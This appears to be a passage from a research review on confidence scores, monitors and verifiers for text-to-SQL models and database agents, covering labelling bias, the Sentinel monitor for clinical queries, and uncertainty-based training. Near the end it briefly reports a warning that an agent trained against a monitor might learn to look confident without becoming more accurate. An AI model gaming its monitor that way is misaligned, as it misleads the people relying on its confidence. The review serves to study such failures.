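Another problem with agreement scores is that the same database is often used both to group queries into execution classes and to label them correct or incorrect. Suppose a model writes 20 queries for the ward B question. Twelve count visits, six count patients and two leave out the ward, and the system returns one that counts visits. If the shipped database has no returning patients, the visit and patient counts are equal, so the first two groups merge into one class with a share of 0.9. On the suite, the two groups split, and the largest class has a share of 0.6.

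| Source of the execution classes | Score | Mark from the shipped database | Mark from the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipped database | 0.9 | right | wrong |
| Test suite | 0.6 | right | wrong |

The higher confidence score fits the label "right" better, and the lower score fits "wrong" better. Each score therefore looks more accurate when evaluated against labels from its own source, even though the returned query is the same.

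Liu and colleagues found this pattern for all four agreement scores on all four models, but never for the two scores based on token probabilities. The next table gives the AUROC of the largest-class share for XiYanSQL and then Kwai, the two models that the experts judged.

| Source of the execution classes | Marks from the shipped database | Marks from the suite | Marks from the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
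| Shipped database | 0.668 / 0.846 | 0.653 / 0.743 | 0.560 / 0.627 |
| Test suite | 0.706 / 0.804 | 0.744 / 0.839 | 0.575 / 0.697 |

The pattern may arise because the suite produces better scores by separating queries that return the same result on the shipped database, or because the scores share the suite's mistakes and only look better. The expert marks can help decide between these explanations because they come from neither the suite nor the shipped database. On the answers that the experts agreed on, the suite-based score led by 0.083 for XiYanSQL and 0.092 for Kwai under the suite's marks. Under the experts' marks, the lead fell to 0.015 for XiYanSQL (plausible range −0.012 to 0.043, which excludes 0.083) but only to 0.070 for Kwai.

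The overall drop in the last column matters even more than these differences. In that column, agreement among 50 XiYanSQL samples was only slightly better than guessing at ranking right answers above wrong ones, whichever databases formed the classes. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, since the expert column uses one set of samples and leaves out answers on which the experts disagreed, but the drop is much larger than the variation between sets of samples would suggest.

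Random marking mistakes would have lowered the measured AUROC instead of raising it. With the error rates the experts found in the suite's marks for XiYanSQL, the formula for random mistakes gives a + b − 1 = 0.823 + 0.368 − 1 = 0.191. Even a perfect score would then have a measured AUROC of only about 0.60. The suite-based score reached 0.744, so the suite's mistakes must be related to the score. A likely reason is that samples disagree most on questions that leave a detail open, and the suite also rejects acceptable answers to those questions. The score would then partly predict whether an answer matches the reference in every detail, instead of whether it answers the question.

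### When almost every answer gets the top score

The choice of databases matters less when a model's samples nearly always agree. In a pilot test on 500 of the original Spider questions, XiYanSQL wrote 20 queries per question. For 465 questions, all 20 queries fell in one execution class, so those questions tied for the top score. On the full development set, with 50 samples per question, rebuilding the system with the suite lowered its suite-marked risk by only 0.64 percentage points.

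Liu and colleagues first planned to study selective risk on those questions, but changed both the measure and the benchmark after the reduction fell just short of their three-point target. They disclose this change, and they fixed the plan for the four models before generating the final samples. The rewording of the questions doesn't seem to create the effect either, since marking on the suite raised the smaller Kwai model's risk by 7.5 points with the original wording and 8.1 with the new one.

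Taking more samples per question doesn't help with the marking problem, because it doesn't change which wrong answers are marked correct with the shipped database. With 10 to 50 samples, the risk measured on that database was too low by an amount that varied by less than 0.7 points for each model.

The study tested four models, all descended from Qwen, on one family of benchmarks, and experts judged only two of the models. Its exact figures may not apply to BIRD, company databases or the strongest models of late 2026.

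### Earlier comparisons affected by the marks

Comparisons between result agreement and other confidence scores are most vulnerable to labeling effects when the same database is used both to group answers by result and to judge their correctness, as in the tests by Maleki and colleagues. This may also help explain why GPT-5.1's own confidence estimates ranked Spider answers better than agreement did when GPT-5.4 judged correctness, but worse when execution results determined it.

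Richardson found that agreement in the text of queries outperformed agreement in their results on BIRD. The labelling problem can't explain this finding, because execution-based labels should have favoured agreement in results.

Rescaled scores and guarantees depend on the correctness labels they are fitted to. When Platt scaling reduces ECE to 0.03 on BIRD, the new score predicts well how often the benchmark will accept an answer. With a quarter of the labels in doubt, that rate could differ considerably from how often the answer is right. Richardson's certificates and the filters that Somov and Tutubalina fitted depend on their labels in the same way.

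Comparisons among token-probability scores are more reliable, because the scores don't use the database and are all evaluated against the same correctness labels. Labeling errors can still bias these comparisons. Checking queries on a single database marks more wrong ones as correct for hard questions, where queries tend to be long. The product of token probabilities gives long queries low scores, so these errors would make it look worse at ranking than it is. This could have contributed to its weaker results on BIRD in the tests by Maleki and colleagues.

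When a model answers directly from a table, correctness labels still depend on a reference answer and a matching rule, even though no database is used to form groups or compare queries. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, compared common matching rules on questions about text. The rules disagreed enough to change how the confidence scores ranked, and choosing a favourable rule could move a method into the top three more often. Voss's comparison of format agreement with sampling on WikiTableQuestions, where Llama's AUROCs differed by only about 0.01, could therefore come out differently under another matching rule.

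## Monitors that read an agent's steps

An agent is a language model that works in a loop instead of writing a single query. It reasons about the question, runs a query, reads the result and decides what to do next, until it returns an answer or gives up. In *Iteration Without Elaboration* (2026), the agent typically starts by loading a few candidate tables and looking up some of their values. A monitor can use the record of the agent's reasoning, queries and results as evidence about whether the answer is correct.

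For the question about patients on ward B, the record might contain these queries:

| Step | Query | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE department = 'B'` | Error: no such column |
| 2 | `SELECT DISTINCT ward FROM visits` | A, B |
| 3 | `SELECT COUNT(*) FROM visits WHERE ward = 'B'` | 3 |

The last query runs without errors, so a score based on it alone would miss the failed column name in step 1, a sign that the agent was guessing at the schema. Empty results are also evidence, and *MCI-SQL* (2026) treats them as a sign of overly strict conditions or a wrong join. But neither sign would reveal the actual mistake in this example, that step 3 counts visits.

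Agents can usually repair visible errors. In *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (2026), an agent for Chicago crime data repaired all 160 queries that failed at first. Four to six questions in every run still got wrong results, mostly because the agent had read an ambiguous question differently or used different logic. The record of an agent's steps can help catch some of these errors. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) describes an agent whose explanation mentions excluding trial accounts while its query includes them, a mismatch that the answer alone would not reveal.

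### How early doubt reaches the answer

An agent's confidence at its last step doesn't account for the chance that its earlier decisions were wrong. Suppose an agent is 60% sure it has picked the right table, and then 99% sure of the query it writes for that table. The token probabilities of the final query reflect only the 99%, but the answer has about a 59% chance of being right. Zhang, Xiong and Wu warn in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) that an early mistake can "poison" everything after it and leave the agent highly confident in a wrong result. UProp, a method described in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), therefore separates the uncertainty of the current step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier ones.

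Multiplying the confidence of all the steps is an obvious remedy, and Ban and colleagues describe it as the conventional way to rank solutions with a step checker. It works if each probability already assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, as in the example above. It can fail if each is only the overall success rate of its step. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the exact formula for two steps:

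```
P(both right) = p1 × p2 + r × sqrt(p1(1 − p1) × p2(1 − p2))
```

Here p1 and p2 are the steps' success rates and r is the correlation between their outcomes. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, both succeed 64% of the time when the outcomes are unrelated, 72% when r is 0.5, and 80% when the steps always fail together. Step errors were correlated in the runs that Lin and colleagues studied. Multiplying the success rates also assumes that one failed step makes the final answer wrong, which is false when an agent recovers from an error such as a misnamed column.

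Simpler ways to combine the steps are also unreliable. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (2026), a score based on token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 on telecom tasks when averaged over the steps, but 0.228 when combined another way. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.205 for sequence probability on airline tasks and 0.485 for verbalized confidence. Failures there showed up instead as repeated actions and a lack of progress. Lin and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

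A classifier can learn from past runs which patterns precede failure. Zhang and colleagues computed 48 features from the token probabilities of every step, such as how confidence changes over the run, and fitted a logistic regression to them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the regression reached an AUROC of 0.706, compared with 0.614 for the last step's token probabilities and 0.593 for verbalized confidence. None of their eight benchmarks involves querying a database.

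### A monitor for hospital queries

*Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026) introduces Sentinel, a monitor for agents that answer EHRSQL questions about intensive-care records. Sentinel has two classifiers, both based on ModernBERT, a small model that processes text but doesn't generate it. One estimates whether the question is answerable from the database, and the other whether the agent's answer will be correct. Both take the question and the agent's steps so far as input.

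Song and colleagues cut each training run into partial records so that the classifiers would work at any point in a run. A three-step run gives four examples: the question alone, then the record after each step. All four are labeled with the run's final outcome, but only the last includes the final answer, so the classifiers learn to predict the outcome from the record so far.

The monitor can intervene at three points:

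1. Before the first step, it can refuse a question that looks unanswerable. It repeats this check after every step. Song and colleagues set the threshold so that it wrongly stopped at most 0.5% of the answerable calibration questions.
2. During the run, it can stop the agent if a correct answer has become unlikely.
3. At delivery, it can withhold the answer under Chow's rule. Song and colleagues tested penalties λ of 1, 4 and 9.

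For the third decision, a set of small decision trees combines the correctness classifier's score with ten features of the run. Four features describe the token probabilities, and three describe execution (the share of empty results, the share of errors and the number of steps). The other three are the number of names missing from the schema, the number of joins the schema doesn't support, and the share of values in the final query that appear in neither the question nor an earlier result. For GPT-4o-mini, the combination raised AUROC on the training data by 0.028. The execution features contributed most of the gain for all five agents, while the token probabilities and schema checks added little.

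Isotonic regression then turns the scores into probabilities. On 2,101 held-out questions, ECE fell from 0.25 to between 0.03 and 0.07. The calibration and held-out questions came from different templates than the training questions, but from the same database.

### Results for five agents

The table shows the accuracy of each agent's answers without the monitor, the AUROC of the correctness classifier, and the Reliability Score without and with the monitor. Refusing every question scores 3%, because 3% of the held-out questions are unanswerable.

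| Agent | Accuracy | AUROC, question only | AUROC, full record | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54% | 0.705 | 0.762 | 8% → 24% | −302% → 3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 0.699 | 0.787 | −2% → 21% | −353% → 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 0.663 | 0.707 | −23% → 6% | −391% → 3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 22% | 0.742 | 0.920 | −46% → 10% | −572% → 3% |
| Phi-4-mini | 9% | 0.782 | 0.921 | −46% → 4% | −464% → 3% |

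With λ = 1, the monitor cut GPT-4o's coverage from 84% to 55% and raised the accuracy of its delivered answers from 54% to 69%. Wrong answers fell from about 39% of all questions to 17%, and correct ones from 45% to 38%, so about three in four of the answers the monitor withheld were wrong. Nearly a third of the delivered answers were still wrong.

With λ = 9, the system withheld almost every answer. Only three of GPT-4o's answers in the held-out set had a calibrated confidence above the threshold of 0.9. Song and colleagues conclude that none of the agents produces enough reliable answers to be useful when errors are penalized this heavily. But the monitor's limited ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones also contributed to this result. GPT-4o answered about 45% of all questions correctly, so a perfect monitor could have delivered those answers, refused the rest and scored about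 48%.

Stopping early saves some computation. With λ = 1, it removed 13% to 28% of steps across the five agents and lowered scores by at most one percentage point. For GPT-4o, it removed 13% of steps without lowering the score. It removes more steps at higher λ, but mostly because the system would have withheld the answers anyway. With λ = 4, it removed 64% of GPT-4o-mini's steps but cut coverage from 17% to 9%.

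The delivery check produced nearly all of the improvement in reliability. The check for unanswerable questions contributed little because the held-out set contains so few of them. Song and colleagues estimate that it would account for about half of GPT-4o's gain if a third of the questions were unanswerable, as in EHRSQL's own test set.

### Loud and quiet failures

The monitor was best at ranking answers from Qwen and Phi, two of the weakest agents. Song and colleagues explain that these agents fail in obvious ways, with records full of SQL errors and quickly invented answers. After a single step, the monitor's AUROC for Qwen had already risen from 0.742 to 0.898. GPT-4o's failures look more like its successes, and the full record raised the monitor's AUROC by only 0.057 over using the question alone.

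In one quiet failure, an agent answered a question about a patient's current hospital stay using all of the patient's past admissions. The query ran and returned a plausible value. The monitor still withheld the answer, so quiet failures can sometimes be detected, although they leave less evidence.

Song and colleagues suggest that the signal may weaken as agents improve. The results are consistent with this but don't establish it, because five agents are too few to separate the effect of ability from that of style. Llama, for example, was right only 31% of the time, yet its failures were the hardest to detect, perhaps because its runs were long and meandering whether or not they succeeded. A stronger monitor might be better at detecting quiet failures. The classifiers are small and aren't given the schema, whereas a larger model could check whether the query's logic fits the question.

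The strongest current agents would provide a better test, but published results for them on Spider 2.0 usually cover only accuracy. A Gemini 3.1 Pro agent in *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) solved 58.2% to 83.1% of the BigQuery tasks, depending on its setup. The agent in *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) solved 103 of 120 tasks on the Snowflake version. Neither result includes a confidence score. The variation in the Gemini agent's accuracy also suggests that a monitor calibrated on one setup may need new labels when the agent's tools change.

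### How far to trust the hospital results

When an answer's result didn't exactly match the reference result, GPT-4o-mini, which is also one of the five agents, judged whether the answer was correct. Two researchers checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with each other on 93. GPT-4o-mini matched them on only 69 of those 93, accepting some wrong answers and rejecting some correct ones. Counting only exact matches as correct lowers GPT-4o's accuracy on the answers it delivered at λ = 1 from 69% to 52%, and the system's lead over refusing everything from 21 percentage points to 3.

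The monitor can also recognize EHRSQL's unanswerable questions by their wording, since those in the training runs came from only about 16 short templates. For GPT-4o, the answerability classifier did slightly better with the question alone (0.988) than with the full record (0.981). In one example, a user asked for a patient's prescriptions "in another department". The agent gave up after seven steps, while the classifier would have rejected the question at once. But Yang and colleagues found that "department" is one of the words that signal an unanswerable question in EHRSQL, so the classifier may simply have learned to react to that word.

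The study compared the monitor with the average entropy of the agent's tokens, but not with verbalized confidence, a self-check or agreement among several runs. Average entropy is a weak baseline. It scored only 0.565 at predicting GPT-4o-mini's correctness, while GPT-4o's check of finished queries did much better in Richardson's BIRD tests. The two benchmarks are too different to rank the methods, so it remains unclear whether reading the whole run is better than carefully checking the last query.

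Song and colleagues also used only one database and trained separate classifiers for each agent, so a hospital that changed its model would need to collect and label new runs. Collecting and labeling runs cost about $4 for GPT-4o-mini and about $110 for GPT-4o.

### Confidence as a training signal

An agent can also use uncertainty to decide what to return, and a developer can use it to train the agent. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2025) does both with an agent that summarizes biomedical databases. The agent runs SQL and Python code, looks up schemas and then writes a summary with several claims.

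At inference, the agent answers each request five times. The first uncertainty measure checks whether it uses the same tables each time. If p is the share of runs that use a table, that table's entropy is

```
H = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)
```

The score is the average entropy over all tables used in at least one run. Suppose five runs all use `visits`, three also use `patients` and one uses `staff`. The entropies are 0, 0.97 and 0.72, so the score is 0.56. The score would be 0 if every run used only `visits`, even if some counted visits and others counted patients.

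The second measure, CoCoA, estimates uncertainty in the output by combining the summaries' token probabilities with how closely the summaries agree in meaning. The agent abstains if the sum of the two measures is above a threshold. Otherwise, it returns the summary with the highest average token probability.

Training uses reinforcement learning, which makes behavior that earns a higher reward more likely. The reward combines whether the code runs, a language model's rating of the summary, and token probabilities as a measure of confidence. Weighting confidence too heavily at the start can discourage the agent from exploring the data. When the weight on confidence was fixed, 30% of the claims about an internal company database were useful, compared with 78% when the weight depended on the rating.

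The table shows results for a public cancer database, then for the internal one. The rejection ratio measures how well CoCoA identifies poor summaries, where 0 means random rejection and 1 means perfect rejection.

| Agent | Correct claims | CoCoA uncertainty | Rejection ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63% / 60% | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.37 / 0.39 |
| After training | 82% / 84% | 0.25 / 0.27 | 0.38 / 0.42 |
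| After training, with abstention | 94% / 90% | 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.47 |

Training made the summaries longer and more accurate. On the cancer database, the average number of correct claims rose from 1.5 to 9.9 with abstention. The agent's ability to recognize its poor summaries improved much less. The paper describes the rejection ratio as roughly doubling, but its tables show increases of only 0.08, about the size of the reported variation. Uncertainty also fell, but this is weak evidence of reliability because the reward directly favored high token probabilities.

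These results come from 20 test requests per database, which the agent answered five times each. A language model judged the claims, and its scores correlated at 0.64 with human ratings on 40 requests. The main results leave out how often the agent abstained, so the gain from abstention is hard to weigh against the lost coverage.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) trains an agent to state at each step how likely the whole run is to succeed, and penalizes the difference between that estimate and the actual outcome. On simulated household, text-game and shopping tasks, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. Nobody has yet shown the same gain for database agents. Song and colleagues suggest using their monitor to train an agent, but warn that the agent might learn to look confident to the monitor without becoming more accurate.

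### Choosing an answer and judging it

Some trained checkers, called verifiers, choose among several candidates instead of deciding whether to return one. Tritto, Farano and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier for finished SQL queries in *Test-Time Verification for Text-to-SQL via Outcome Reward Models*. They sampled 32 queries for each training question, ran them and labelled each "Yes" if its result matched the reference and "No" if it didn't. They trained the verifier to predict this label from the schema, the question and the query. For a new question, the system returns the candidate with the highest probability of "Yes".

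OmniSQL-7B wrote the candidates, and a second copy of the model served as the verifier.

| Selection from 32 queries | BIRD | Spider test set |
|---|---|---|
| One query, no selection | 63.89% | 84.02% |
| Majority vote | 66.95% | 85.47% |
| Verifier | 68.90% | 87.47% |
| Best possible selection | 80.57% | 93.29% |

On BIRD, the verifier improves on the vote by about one-seventh as much as a perfect selector could. Going from 8 to 32 candidates raised the best possible result by 4.4 percentage points but the verifier's by only 0.4. A larger verifier with 32 billion parameters did slightly worse. The training labels depend on matching results on a single database, so they may teach the verifier to accept some wrong queries.

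In *TaTToo*, Zou, Roy and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to the steps of reasoning about a table, as Tang and colleagues did. They first examined 500 wrong answers that an existing step checker had selected. In 47.7% of them, the model had looked up the wrong part of the table, and in another 34.3% it had misused what it found. The checker's scores barely changed when they replaced the retrieved part of the table with a random one, so the checker wasn't testing whether the data fitted the question.

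TaTToo's 8-billion-parameter checker can look up cells and run code. When it judges a later step, it receives the relevant part of the table again, because models tend to lose track of data they retrieved many steps earlier. With 32 candidates, it raised accuracy on WikiTableQuestions to 74.9%, compared with 67.0% for a majority vote and 73.1% for GenPRM, a checker four times its size. On TableBench's numerical questions, the figures were 78.1%, 66.5% and 74.2%, respectively. TaTToo's training data included WikiTableQuestions, which may have helped it on that benchmark.

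A good selector can still be a poor source of confidence. Suppose that a verifier scores two candidates for each of two questions:

| Question | First candidate | Second candidate | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 0.40 | Wrong, 0.30 | Correct, 0.40 |
| 2 | Wrong, 0.90 | Wrong, 0.80 | Wrong, 0.90 |

The verifier makes the best possible choice both times, since the second question has no correct candidate. But a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the correct answer and return the wrong one. Choosing among candidates depends only on how their scores rank within a question, while deciding when to abstain also requires scores that are comparable across questions.

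Conversely, a score based only on the question can't choose among candidates, because it gives them all the same value, yet such a score had an AUROC of 0.705 for GPT-4o in Song and colleagues' tests. Similarly, from the first step, the agents in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* recognized tasks on which they would fail, but they were worse at telling successful from failed attempts at the same task.

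Tritto et al. and Zou et al. measured the accuracy of the selected answers, but that doesn't show how well the scores would work for deciding when to abstain. Taking the highest of 32 scores also favors candidates that the verifier overrates, so the selected score will tend to be too high. A developer who wanted to use it as a confidence score would need to rescale it on selected answers, not on randomly drawn candidates, and then measure its AUROC across questions.
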